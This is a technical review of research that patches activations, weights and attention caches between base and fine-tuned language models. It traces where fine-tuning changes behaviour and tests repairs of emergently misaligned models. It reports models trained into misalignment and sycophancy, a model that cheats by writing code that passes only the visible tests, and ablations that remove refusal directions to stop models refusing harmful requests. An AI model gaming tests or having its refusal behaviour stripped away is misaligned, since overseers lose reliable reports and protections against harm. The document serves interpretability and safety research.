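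Patching the value fetchers does not show where fine-tuning made the change, because their activations in Goat already include the benefit of any better position information from earlier heads. Patching the position transmitters also improves performance, which suggests that part of the improvement arises earlier, and Prakash and colleagues suspect that it has several sources.

When they kept only the heads of Goat's circuit active in Llama and averaged out the rest, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77, which closed about two thirds of the gap without any fine-tuned activations. They suspect that some of Llama's heads work against the correct answer. If so, fine-tuning may help partly by reducing this interference, and a patch that raises accuracy does not necessarily add new information. The study covers one task and three fine-tuned models, and they leave open whether other fine-tuning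 preserves mechanisms in the same way.

### The claim that alignment sits in the middle layers

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, applied cross-model patching to a much broader property, agreement with human preferences. The models were Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, and the test data were 80 pairs of replies in which people had marked one reply as better. For a prompt $x$ with preferred reply $y^+$ and rejected reply $y^-$, the score is

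$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Chaudhury copied the tuned model's states into the base model one layer at a time. The score rose most around layer 8 (of 16, counting from 0) and changed little when the states came from early or late layers. Copying the base model's own states back into it had almost no effect, and random noise had almost none either. Mixing in more of the tuned state raised the score steadily. Chaudhury concludes that preference alignment is concentrated in a bottleneck in the middle of the network.

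The weak effect of late patches is a problem for this conclusion, because a full patch after the last layer should reproduce the donor's score almost exactly. Chaudhury also found that copying base states into the tuned model changed little. Both results would make sense if the two models already scored the pairs about equally. The peak at layer 8 would then be an overshoot by a hybrid network, like those Laubrock found, rather than a behaviour that only the tuned model has. Alternatively, the patches may have covered less than the full state, though the paper does not describe them that way.

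The paper is also unclear about which kind of training the experiment tested. Its conclusion is about preference tuning, but the methods section describes the tuned model as supervised fine-tuned, and a figure caption labels it DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies). Instruction-tuned models are often trained with both methods, and comparing such a model with its base model cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning.

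Chaudhury also claims that alignment occupies very few dimensions. As evidence, he reports that patching only the four largest principal components of the tuned states had an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full states. According to the text, these four components hold about 15% of the variance, but the accompanying table gives 0.986. The result would support the claim only if the 15% figure is right, because if the table is right, the reduced patch was nearly a complete copy and should have the same effect.

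A regression meant to confirm the importance of layer 8 has a similar weakness. It predicts the gain from the distance between the two models' states at each layer, and only layer 8 has a nonzero coefficient. But that coefficient is negative (−0.18), so a larger difference between the models went with a smaller gain. With one pair of models and 80 examples, the study at best justifies testing the middle layers of other models.

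*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) is better suited to the question because it isolates the effect of preference training. The researchers copied activations from a model trained with DPO into the version with supervised fine-tuning only. They ranked individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks by how much their activations differed between the two models, then copied them in that order. Copying about 20,000 neurons, or 3 to 6% of the total, recovered more than 90% of the DPO model's safety performance. As a control, they copied the same number of random neurons in each layer, and from the comparison they concluded that safety depends on the selected neurons. They also point out that copying enough neurons always restores the donor's behaviour, so high recovery is informative only when the set is small. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), an even narrower change,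 copying a low-dimensional difference, raised a base model's accuracy from 36.3% to 73.0%.

### Which properties transfer in which direction

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions that had undergone either supervised fine-tuning alone or all stages of post-training. Most of the tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Whether a transfer between models worked depended on the property and the direction of transfer.

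| Property and what was moved | From base to tuned model | From tuned to base model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge, state at one token | Almost always works | Often fails |
| Truthfulness, one direction | Works as well as the tuned model's own | No result reported |
| Refusal, one direction | Mostly fails | Works, according to earlier research by Kissane and colleagues |

To study factual knowledge, Du and colleagues had models judge statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the state at one token and layer from a run on a matching true statement, such as one about Paris, and measured whether the answer moved towards "TRUE". Within each model, copying had an effect at the same tokens and layers before and after fine-tuning. On seven datasets, the maps of these effects for Llama's base and instruction-tuned versions had correlations of at least 0.98. Between models,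 base states worked in the tuned models, but tuned states often had no effect in the base models. Du and colleagues infer that fine-tuning keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones that the base model cannot use.

This result does not necessarily conflict with the success of Prakash and colleagues, because the tests differed. Prakash and colleagues gave both models the same prompt and copied dozens of heads at once. Du and colleagues copied a single state from a run on a different statement, so the patch had to transfer the identity of another city as well as work across models. Copying a single state can also miss a change that is spread over several positions. Laubrock found such a case with negated statements. Linear classifiers could read the truth almost perfectly from the states of every model, but several base models did not use it in their answers until later training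 repaired them. Exchanging states showed that by the middle layers the repair was at the positions after the statement. In lower layers the statement's own states also contributed, strongly in one of the four models. Loos and Eberle found that fine-tuned behaviours also transfer through the attention cache, mainly at the positions of the system prompt and the chat template.

Du and colleagues computed a truthfulness direction as the difference between a model's average activations on true and on false statements. A classifier built from the base model's direction separated the instruction-tuned Llama's activations on true and false statements about as well as one built from the tuned model's own direction, with differences of less than 4 percentage points on six datasets. Adding or subtracting the base direction also flipped the tuned model's answers almost as well as using its own.

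They calculated the refusal direction in the same way from harmful and harmless requests. Removing the instruction-tuned Llama's own direction lowered its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%. Removing the supervised-only version's direction lowered them to 36%, but removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Results were similar for Gemma-2-9B, which refused 0% of harmful requests after its own direction was removed and 87% after the base model's was removed.

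Du and colleagues count Qwen-1.5-0.5B as a further failure, but their figures are mixed. Removing the base model's direction lowered refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the model's own direction. Adding the base direction to harmless requests worked less well, causing refusals in 27% of cases, compared with 68% for the model's own direction. The failure in Llama may also reflect a poor estimate of the base direction. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own direction lowered this only to 17%. Because the direction had so little effect in the base model, it is a weak test of whether training moved it.

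### Grafting weights at selected positions

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to patching. Overwriting the residual stream deletes everything that earlier layers put there and imports everything the donor's earlier layers computed. Suppose a fine-tuned model has learned which actor appears in a new film with Brad Pitt. The experimenter copies its state at the last token of "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" into the base model at a late layer, and the base model now names the co-star. The patch gives the same result whether the fine-tuned model added the name to the stream while processing "Brad Pitt" and attention then carried it to the last token, or the model retrieved the name only at the last token.

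Copying a single head's output deletes much less, but it still brings in the effects of the donor's earlier states, as with the value fetchers.

Nief and colleagues avoid it by exchanging weights instead of activations. For each component $c$ (such as one weight matrix in one layer) and each token position $t$, a switch $\gamma_c(t)$ selects which model's weights to use:

$$\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{base}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

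The software processes the prompt one token at a time, swaps weights between tokens, and keeps the cached keys and values. If only the last token uses fine-tuned weights, it attends to keys and values that the base model computed for all earlier tokens. Each swapped component reads the residual stream and adds its own output. The software doesn't overwrite activations, and the only fine-tuned computation comes from the weights the experimenter selected.

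They fine-tuned four models of 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters on roughly 10,000 short texts about invented films. They counted an answer as correct if the co-star's name was among the five most likely next tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two places left accuracy near zero.

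In some models and sentences, one of the two places was enough. Nief and colleagues therefore distinguish an "enrichment" route, in which the weights add the new fact at the actor's name, from a "recall" route, in which the weights at the last token retrieve the fact even though it wasn't added at the name. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia. GPT-2 XL performed fairly well when only the last token kept its base weights, so other tokens may extract the fact from an enriched name.

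A model trained on "A starred with B" usually does not learn that B starred with A. The researchers used this gap to find the components behind recall. They trained one model on the facts in both orders and another in only one order, so the second had learned the type of sentence but not the facts in the tested direction. At the last token, they copied weights from the first model into the second. In Gemma and Llama, copying the attention output matrices and the feed-forward blocks worked nearly as well as copying all the weights, and those in the last quarter of the layers provided most of the effect. Leaving out the output matrices reduced accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. New facts of this kind therefore depend on changes to both attention and the feed-forward blocks.

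The evidence comes from small models and mostly from template sentences. Gemma showed the same pattern after training on 20 Wikipedia articles about real films, but each route alone was weaker. Grafting also caused some models to assign most of their probability to common words such as "the". Nief and colleagues attribute this to a mixture of features that do and do not contain the new fact.

Weights moved into another model may also not receive the inputs they were trained on. In Zhou's spliced models, for example, instruction-tuned upper layers lost most of their effect when they received the base model's states. A failed weight transfer is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant, because the component may work only together with changes elsewhere in the model.

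### Where a change originates and where it shows

Weight grafting is mainly used to find the token at which the fine-tuned computation happens. Weight patching, which Sun and colleagues applied to instruction following, swaps a component's weights at all positions to find which components hold the change. They also patched activations on the same inputs with the same measure, so their results can be used to directly compare weight patching with activation patching.

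Their tests used Llama models of 3 to 13 billion parameters and six instructions that software can check, such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas. They propose that heads in the middle layers route a signal from neurons in the early layers, and their main evidence comes from the capitals instruction. The two methods ranked mostly different components highest. Disabling a few of the middle heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered little. Disabling the early neurons reduced performance more, and restoring them recovered much more.

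Tracing backwards from the heads somewhat supports this account. Sun and colleagues searched for the neurons that feed each of the 20 highest-scoring heads and compared them with the neurons that weight patching had found. The two sets overlapped by 34 to 37% on average, depending on the model, and by 54 to 57% for the best-matching head. The improvement seen in the outputs of Llama-7B's value fetchers could likewise be partly produced elsewhere, but we cannot tell from Prakash and colleagues' experiment because they did not move the weights.

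Sun and colleagues moved all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output weights, because several heads can share the same keys and values. If fine-tuning changed a head mainly in its keys or values, the head would therefore look unimportant, which biases the comparison toward neurons. Testing one component at a time also understates the importance of components that work together. Disabling a fairly small set of early neurons could make performance collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. The researchers tested only the six instructions for which they could extract a strong enough internal signal, so the pattern may not hold for the instructions they left out.

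Testing every neuron exactly is also slow. It took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for the 13-billion one. A gradient-based approximation took less than half a minute, but it agreed with the exact method on only 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the smaller model and 49% in the larger.

Editing the weights permanently requires knowing where the change originates, but a patch applied while the model runs can also work at later components that only pass the behaviour on. In the experiments on capitals, copying fine-tuned activations into the base model's middle heads could not create the behaviour, yet disabling those heads in the fine-tuned model largely removed it. A component may therefore still be a suitable place to repair the fine-tuned model even if copying its activations into the base model does not transfer the behaviour.

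## Restoring base-model states in the residual stream and attention heads

Patching in activations from the base model could repair a fine-tuned model. Experiments have restored either the whole residual stream at one layer or the outputs of a few attention heads. Most use models that researchers deliberately trained to give bad advice.

### A model that became misaligned despite a training penalty

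*BLOCK-EM* is mainly about preventing fine-tuning on a narrow task from causing misalignment elsewhere. Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and Guannan Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, on incorrect financial advice. Ordinary LoRA training on 5,900 examples raised the rate of misaligned replies to unrelated prompts from 0% to 40%. To prevent this, they used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features in the state after layer 20 that could both cause and suppress misalignment. During training, they penalised any movement of these features in the harmful direction, relative to the frozen base model. A moderate penalty roughly halved the misalignment after one pass through the data.

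Misalignment returned with longer training. The checkpoint chosen for patching had trained on the data twice, under a penalty three times as strong as the moderate one, and about 32% of its replies were misaligned. The penalty term had stayed near zero throughout, so the model had not relearned the behaviour through the 20 features.

The penalty constrains only what layers 1 to 20 can learn. The misalignment might therefore depend on other features at layer 20, or layers 21 to 32 might have learned to produce it from an apparently harmless state. The autoencoder's features might also have changed meaning during training, though this is less likely because the autoencoder still reconstructed the states well. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used patching to test whether the misalignment was already present at layer 20 or arose above it. A model misaligned without the penalty might respond differently to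 the same patches, because the penalty blocked the way ordinary fine-tuning produces misalignment.

### Patching the prompt or the reply

In one experiment, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's states at all prompt tokens with the base model's after a chosen layer, then let the model write its reply without further changes. They repeated this for each layer. Patches below layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patches at layer 20 or above, and no patch led to incoherent replies or refusals.

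The other experiment patched only the reply, and only after layer 20. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the replacement is

$$h_t^{(20)}[\text{recipient}] \;\leftarrow\; h_t^{(20)}[\text{donor}] \qquad \text{for } t > T$$

Misaligned replies fell from about 32% to 0%, with 0% incoherent replies and 2% refusals. The two patches leave different parts of the fine-tuned computation in place:

| | Prompt-only patch after layer $l$ | Decode-time patch after layer 20 |
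|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | Fine-tuned layers above $l$ work on base states | All 32 layers are fine-tuned |
| Reply tokens | All 32 layers are fine-tuned | Fine-tuned layers 21 to 32 work on base states |
| How the fine-tuned layers below the patch still affect the reply | Through their cached keys and values for the prompt, and by processing every reply token | Only through the prompt states from which layers 21 to 32 computed their keys and values |

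Under the decode-time patch, the fine-tuned layers 1 to 20 still process every reply token and read their own cached keys and values. The patch then overwrites the result, so this computation does not affect the output. Their earlier effect on the prompt remains, because the upper layers stored it in their part of the cache. The formula also leaves the last prompt token unpatched. If the software followed the formula exactly, the fine-tuned model chose the first token of every reply without any base activations.

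The fine-tuned layers 21 to 32 could not produce the misalignment from base states at the reply tokens, even though the fine-tuned model had processed the prompt. These layers may still contribute to the misalignment, because a behaviour that needs both halves of the network would also disappear under this patch. In Zhou's experiments, instruction-tuned upper layers lost most of their effect when they received base states.

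Ustaomeroglu and Qu also repeated the training with layers 21 to 32 frozen. Misalignment returned again, so changes in the lower layers can be enough to produce it. However, a model with frozen upper layers can only learn in the lower ones. Training could change every layer of the patched model, so the changes that caused its misalignment may have been distributed differently across layers.

All these rates come from 29 prompts. Two judge models graded the severity of each reply from 1 to 5, with separate labels for refusals and for incoherent, absurd or off-topic text. A reply counted as misaligned at 4 or 5, and the researchers averaged the two judges' rates. If each prompt received one reply, the true misalignment rate could be as high as about 10% even though no misaligned replies were observed, and a 2% refusal rate would mean that only one judge labelled one reply a refusal. The fall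 from 32% is too large to be chance, but 29 prompts are too few to show that the patch removes misalignment completely.

It is also unknown whether the patched model still gave bad financial advice, which in *BLOCK-EM* stands in for whatever skill a developer wants to teach. *BLOCK-EM* reports scores on held-out financial questions for the training penalty, but not for the patched model. The patch could therefore have reached 0% misalignment by removing a side effect or by removing most of what fine-tuning had taught. The second is plausible because the base model performs the computation of 20 of the 32 layers for every patched reply token.

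### What the layer sweep can show

Prompt patches have a stronger effect at lower layers, which Ustaomeroglu and Qu treat as weak evidence that those layers set up the misalignment. The simpler explanation is that a prompt patch at a higher layer has fewer attention layers left through which to affect the reply.

The same decline appears when both prompts run through a single model, so fine-tuning plays no role in the comparison. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) reports such patches in a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1. At a reasoning token that determines the answer, patching has less effect in later layers. At about the same depth, patches to the last tokens before the answer begin to have an effect. Attention has probably carried the information forward by then, so changing it at its original position comes too late.

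Patches at the last prompt token can show the opposite trend. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) replaced that token's state in a weather request with its state in a greeting, and measured the change in the score of the model's preferred next token. In Gemma 3 4B, the average effect rose from 3.4 at layer 15 to 10.7 at layer 33, the final layer. The effect was also largest at the final layer in Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers do not treat the layer with the largest effect as the location of a mechanism.

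A sweep can therefore slope up or down depending on which tokens the patch covers and which output the experimenter measures. *BLOCK-EM* patched all prompt tokens and had judges score whole replies. Under these conditions, the sweep should decline in the upper layers regardless of where training changed the network.

But the number of remaining layers can't fully explain a patch's effect, because on its own it predicts the strongest effect at the bottom of the network. The LoRA adapters don't change the embeddings, so both models start with identical vectors and a patch before layer 1 would do nothing. A patch can help only after the two models' states differ in a way that matters for the behaviour. In a complete sweep, the effect must therefore start at zero, rise, and fall again as the remaining layers run out. The position of the peak depends on both this difference and the number of layers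 left.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a curve of this shape. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, with a fixed system prompt in front of every training example. They then restored the base model's states at one layer at a time while the model processed the prompt. In a model that had learned to write code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones, patches in layers 0 to 8 and 20 to 35 left the cheating intact, while patches in layers 11 to 19 reduced it, for example from 72% to 46% at layer 16. The earliest patches did not reduce the cheating even though they had the most layers to act through, either because the two models' states hardly differed yet or because the fine-tuned layers above restored the behaviour.

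These patches covered either the tokens before the user's message or the short header that opens the assistant's reply, but not the message itself. Unpatched tokens could therefore pass information from the fine-tuned model back to the patched ones in later layers. *BLOCK-EM* patched every prompt token, which may be why patches at lower layers worked better there.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the best place to patch depends on how broadly a behaviour has spread. In models that mentioned goblins only under the system prompt used in training, restoring the tokens before the user's message reduced the behaviour substantially, while restoring the assistant header did little. The pattern reversed in a model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", which mentioned goblins under many other prompts. Across the models trained to mention goblins or to cheat on tests, restoring the early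 tokens tended to have a larger effect when the behaviour was narrower, and restoring the header a smaller one. Emergent misalignment is broad by definition, so the assistant header would be the natural place to start, although this experiment did not include misaligned models.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's interpretation of their sweep is therefore possible but not established. Repeating the decode-time patch at every layer would test it better, because that patch acts directly on the reply tokens. *BLOCK-EM* reports that patch only at layer 20. If misalignment fell mainly as the patch moved from, say, layer 5 to layer 12, the fine-tuned versions of those layers would be important for producing it in the replies.

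### Seventeen attention heads in a bad-medical-advice model

Restoring a whole state brings back everything that the base model's lower layers computed. An exploratory experiment from 2026 restored far less. It used a LoRA fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that gives bad medical advice. The experimenter treated each of the model's 784 attention heads as a unit and divided the feed-forward block in each of the 28 layers into eight slices of 2,368 neurons, giving 1,008 units in total. The search for units worth restoring had four steps:

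1. Rank all units by how much the adapter changed their weights, and keep the top 200.
2. Copy each unit's activations from the base model on its own, and measure how far this shifts the scores on multiple-choice medical questions from the unsafe answer to the safe one. Keep only units more than three robust standard deviations above the median.
3. Score the remaining units on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to detect those that seem to help only because they damage the model.
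4. Combine units one at a time, starting with the best, and keep each addition only if the medical score improves and the science score stays within a set limit.

The search ended with 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no feed-forward slices. The experimenter then compared the patched model with other remedies on 36 medical questions not used in the search. A language model rated each written answer as safe, borderline or unsafe without being shown which method had produced it.

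| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe | Share of the gap in safe answers closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| Fine-tuned model, unpatched | 3 | 4 | 29 | 0% |
| 17 heads from the base model | 27 | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 | 74% |
| Removing a single direction | 10 | 8 | 18 | 26% |
| System prompt asking for safe advice | 10 | 3 | 23 | 26% |
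| Crosscoder feature | 1 | 4 | 31 | −7% |

The single direction is the difference between the two models' average activations on medical prompts. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained jointly on both models to find features that only one of them uses. Here it found no feature specific enough to the fine-tuned model, and the closest candidate responded to chat formatting rather than medicine.

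Patching changed the model's written answers. The patched model calculated a child's dose from body weight instead of recommending a flat 500 mg, and it treated chest tightness after one flight of stairs as a possible heart problem.

Few-shot prompting with three safe examples, the simplest alternative, came close to the patch. On 36 questions, the patched model gave 27 safe answers and the prompted model gave 23, a difference that could easily be chance. The patched model gave 1 unsafe answer and the prompted model gave 9. If the answers were independent, two equally good methods would differ this much in fewer than 2% of comparisons. The patch therefore probably prevents more dangerous answers than few-shot prompting does. But few-shot prompting requires neither the base model nor access to activations, so any more complicated repair should have to beat it.

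The experimenter thinks patching the 17 heads worked better than removing the direction because the behaviour is spread over many weak contributors, but the comparison doesn't isolate this cause. The experimenter had selected the heads for their effect on medical safety scores, and patching them supplied information from the base model about each question. Removing a direction takes the same component out of every state and adds no information about the question. A fairer test would allow several directions, chosen with an equally thorough search.

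Patching the 17 chosen heads shifted the medical scores towards the safe answers by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units, which supports the choice of heads. However, patching the chosen heads also raised the margin of the correct answers on the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so part of the medical gain may come from a general push towards correct answers. Accuracy on the science questions was 100% either way, so the patch did not damage the model.

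The units that training changed most were not the ones that affected the behaviour. The rank correlation between the size of the weight change and the behavioural effect was −0.167. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that weight patching and activation patching pick out different components. The experimenter describes the adapter as altering only the output matrices of feed-forward blocks. If so, all 17 heads had identical weights in both models, and the patch worked by blocking the effects of changes made elsewhere.

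However, that description is hard to reconcile with the search. If no head had changed, a ranking by weight change would have put every changed slice above every head, so it's unclear how the successful heads entered the top 200. The correlation is a good reason not to choose units from the weights alone, but its exact value is not very reliable.

The experimenter repeated the search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same kind of fine-tuning. The first attempt failed, stopping after five units, because the limit on changes in the science score had been set for Qwen and was too strict for Llama's smaller scores. After trying 13 settings, the experimenter obtained a set of 14 units. On 30 held-out questions, the patched Llama gave 19 safe answers, compared with 3 without the patch and 24 from its base model, which closes 76% of the gap. On the same questions, the patched Qwen gave 25 safe answers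 and its own base model only 22, which shows how much such counts can vary. Removing the limit worked just as well for Llama, so the limit did not make the repair safer in that model.

Both models were LoRA fine-tunes, the experimenter used a single random seed, and no clinician checked the answers. The experimenter suggests that the patch keeps what fine-tuning added and removes only its side effects, but this experiment could not test that. The training data was meant to teach bad medical advice, and it taught nothing that a developer would want to keep. The science questions don't test the claim either, because the base model could already answer them. If a fine-tuned model has nothing worth preserving, using the base model alone would be simpler and would take less compute than running both. The experimenter also tried to create the behaviour by adding the single direction to the base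 model, but this produced few unsafe answers.

### Heads that recur in three misaligned models

The 17-head search started from scratch for each model. Some of that work might be unnecessary if different misaligned models depend on the same heads. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each fine-tuned with LoRA on bad advice about a different subject (medicine, finance or extreme sports). On 168 prompts outside the training subjects, 27 to 35% of the models' replies were misaligned. A fourth model, trained on benign medical advice, served as a control.

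They used 50 prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned reply. For each fine-tuned model and layer, they averaged the model's activations for each kind of reply and took the difference between the two averages as a misalignment direction. They then copied one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far this moved the base model's state towards the direction at layer 23 of 36. They tested all 368 heads below that layer and selected heads by how well they transferred this sign of misalignment. They tested the repair separately.

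Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five for every model. All the top-five heads were in layers 17 to 22, which have 96 heads in total. Three random sets of five heads from those 96 would have about 0.01 heads in common on average, so the overlap is not a coincidence.

The result may still partly reflect the experiment's design. The models share their starting weights and training recipe, and Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same pairs of replies, which the medical model had written. Any direction derived from these texts will partly encode their wording and subject matter, whichever model processes them.

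To repair each fine-tuned model, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the base model's outputs at every token of the prompt and reply. They sampled 16 replies to each of nine new prompts. A reply counted as misaligned if the judge scored it below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. As controls, they restored ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the top five.

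| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned replies, unpatched | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five selected heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads restored, average of ten sets | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Coherent replies out of 144, unpatched | 109 | 118 | 113 |
| Coherent replies out of 144, selected heads restored | 115 | 132 | 132 |

In every model, restoring the selected heads reduced misalignment more than restoring any of the ten random sets. The number of coherent replies also rose, so garbled text does not explain the improvement. Restoring five of the network's 576 heads removed about three quarters of the misaligned replies in the finance and sports models, but only about two fifths in the medical model. For the medical model, the advantage over random heads was 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2, so it could be quite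 small.

The head search may explain this difference. When Haseeb and Tahir copied the five fine-tuned heads into the base model together, it shifted towards the misalignment direction by about 22% of the full gap between the models in the medical case, 48% in finance and 52% in sports. The medical model's misalignment seems to be spread over more components, so patching a larger set of heads might repair it better.

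Sharing the same heads does not mean that the heads do the same thing. To test this, Haseeb and Tahir copied the three shared heads' outputs between the misaligned models. They measured the preference $S$ for a misaligned reply, which is its average log-probability per token minus that of the aligned reply. For a donor $A$ and a target $M$, the recovered share of the target's own head effect is

$$\mathcal{R}_{A \to M} = \frac{S_{\text{heads from } A} - S_{\text{heads from base}}}{S_M - S_{\text{heads from base}}}$$

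A value of 1 means that the donor's heads have the same effect on this preference as the target's own. The average ranged from 0.59 for medical heads in the finance model to 1.19 for sports heads in the medical model. In the finance model, base heads lowered $S$ from 0.013 to −0.107, medical heads lowered it to −0.037, and sports heads lowered it to 0.004.

The averages are imprecise because each transfer has at most nine pairs of replies. The interval for the sports-to-medical transfer, for example, runs from 0.78 to 1.67. The ratio also doesn't show whether restoring the base heads decreased or increased the preference for the misaligned reply. On one of the nine prompts, restoring them increased that preference in all three models, and a donor that reproduced the target's effect still scored well. Similar effects could also reflect similar changes further down in the network.

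Even so, the results suggest that models trained on different subjects share some components. They don't necessarily conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who took a direction from an insecure-code model and found that removing it from a medical model made misalignment worse. All three models here learned from bad advice in ordinary prose, whereas Li and colleagues' direction came from a model trained on code. Whether models share components may depend on the format of their training data as well as on the kind of misbehaviour they learn.

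As a control, Haseeb and Tahir restored the medical model's five heads in the benign medical model. Its average preference barely changed, moving from −0.151 to −0.147 on ten pairs of replies. The patch therefore doesn't shift every medical fine-tune towards aligned replies, although a benign model has little misalignment to remove. On 30 elementary mathematics questions, restoring the heads changed each model's score by at most one correct answer. As with the 17-head repair, this tests an ability the base model already has. Haseeb and Tahir did not measure whether the patched models still gave the advice they were trained to give.

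They also did not test whether restoring heads identified in one model would reduce misaligned replies in another, even for models with the same base. This shortcut would rely on shared heads, but the three shared heads were tested only on preferences between fixed replies. In the repair experiment, each model generated its replies with its own top five heads restored.

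## Restoring the base model's attention cache

Patching the residual stream or attention heads overwrites what a model computes at the patched tokens. An experimenter can instead replace keys and values in the KV cache. This changes only what each new token receives from earlier ones, and the fine-tuned weights still process the new token.

### What a cache patch changes

A cache patch replaces the recipient's keys and values for earlier positions with the donor's, usually in every layer. The recipient's weights still compute the current token's query, key and value, its feed-forward outputs and the scores for the next token. Above the first layer, these weights operate on altered inputs, because the current token's state already includes information that attention read from the donor's cache.

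In a standard transformer, later positions receive internal information from earlier ones only through the cache. Loos and Eberle therefore use it to separate two ways fine-tuning could change behaviour, by altering how the model processes the prompt or how it generates the reply. If the base model shows the new behaviour when it continues from the fine-tuned model's cache, the change in prompt processing is enough to produce it. If the fine-tuned model loses the behaviour when it continues from the base model's cache, the behaviour depended on the fine-tuned model's own cache.

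A residual-stream patch at a single layer separates the two less cleanly than a cache patch, because the fine-tuned layers above it can rebuild the behaviour at the patched positions. But a cache patch replaces all layers at once, so it doesn't show which layers matter.

### Twelve behaviours in three models

Loos and Eberle started with instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, training a separate model for each task. They used rank-32 LoRA with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and trained for one epoch on 3,000 to 15,700 examples.

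| Class | What the fine-tuned models learned |
|---|---|
| Conventions | Answering in German; writing without capital letters; refusing harmless requests; reasoning step by step although the prompt asks for only the final number |
| Dispositions | Emergent misalignment from bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports (three tasks); endorsing users' false claims, learned from conversations about geography |
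| Capabilities | Turning shipping notes into JSON records in a house style; parsing English requests into labelled trees; transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols (two tasks) |

The experiments use three patches, each covering a different amount of the cache. The smallest covers every prompt token except the last, the next covers the whole prompt, and the largest also covers the reply. To patch the reply, both models process each new token. After the recipient generates the next token, the donor's keys and values for the current token replace the recipient's.

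The recipient samples the first word of the reply in the same way whether or not the patch includes the last prompt token. It processes that token with its own weights while attending to the donor's cache, and if the patch includes the token, the software replaces its keys and values only afterwards. The two patches can therefore give different results only because later tokens attend to that position.

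For every task, model, direction and amount patched, the researchers sampled 20 replies to each of 43 to 150 prompts. Copying the fine-tuned cache into the base model transferred most conventions well. The weakest was lowercase writing in Qwen2.5, which levelled off at about 48% of replies. Dispositions also transferred substantially once the patch included the last prompt token. With the largest patch, the cache of the Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice raised its base model's misalignment rate from 0% to 4.8%, compared with 7.2% in the fine-tuned model. This recovered two thirds of a small gap. Capabilities mostly did not transfer, apart from some of the phonetic transcription.

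Patching in the other direction is the potential repair. When the fine-tuned models continued from the base model's cache, most conventions and dispositions disappeared. Sycophancy needed the larger patches. Capabilities were much more robust, although JSON extraction and parsing suffered when the patch also covered the reply. Combining the two directions gives four possible outcomes:

| | Fine-tuned model relies on its own cache | Fine-tuned model does not rely on it |
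|---|---|---|
| Its cache is sufficient for the base model to show the behaviour | German, lowercase, refusal, misalignment, sycophancy; step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| Its cache is not sufficient | Misalignment in the Qwen models, if the patch omits the last prompt token | JSON extraction, parsing, both transcription tasks |

The classification is approximate. Lowercase writing in Qwen2.5 moved only partway in either direction. The base version of Llama already reasoned step by step noticeably often, so its cell provides little evidence about fine-tuning.

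Loos and Eberle suggest that when the cache carries a behaviour, LoRA training has acted like learned steering, changing the model's representation of the prompt in a way that activates something the base model can already do. Their tasks fit this explanation. An explicit instruction can produce all four conventions without any training, whereas the JSON task depends on key names and codes that appear only in the training data. A cache can hold such knowledge in principle. They cite experiments in which specially trained keys and values performed as well as fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, but their own result is about what ordinary fine-tuning puts into the cache.

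These results are encouraging for repairing misaligned models, but incomplete. Restoring the prompt cache removed misalignment in some models and left a learned skill mostly intact in others, but no model had learned both, so the experiment doesn't show that one patch can remove misalignment and keep the skill. A patch would probably also remove wanted conventions, such as a required language or tone. The repair also requires the base model to be safer than the fine-tuned one. Loos and Eberle cite an attempt by Lin and colleagues (2026) to save computation by giving instruction-tuned models the cache of their pretrained versions. Most of the models tested became more harmful, and the reused values mattered more than the reused keys.

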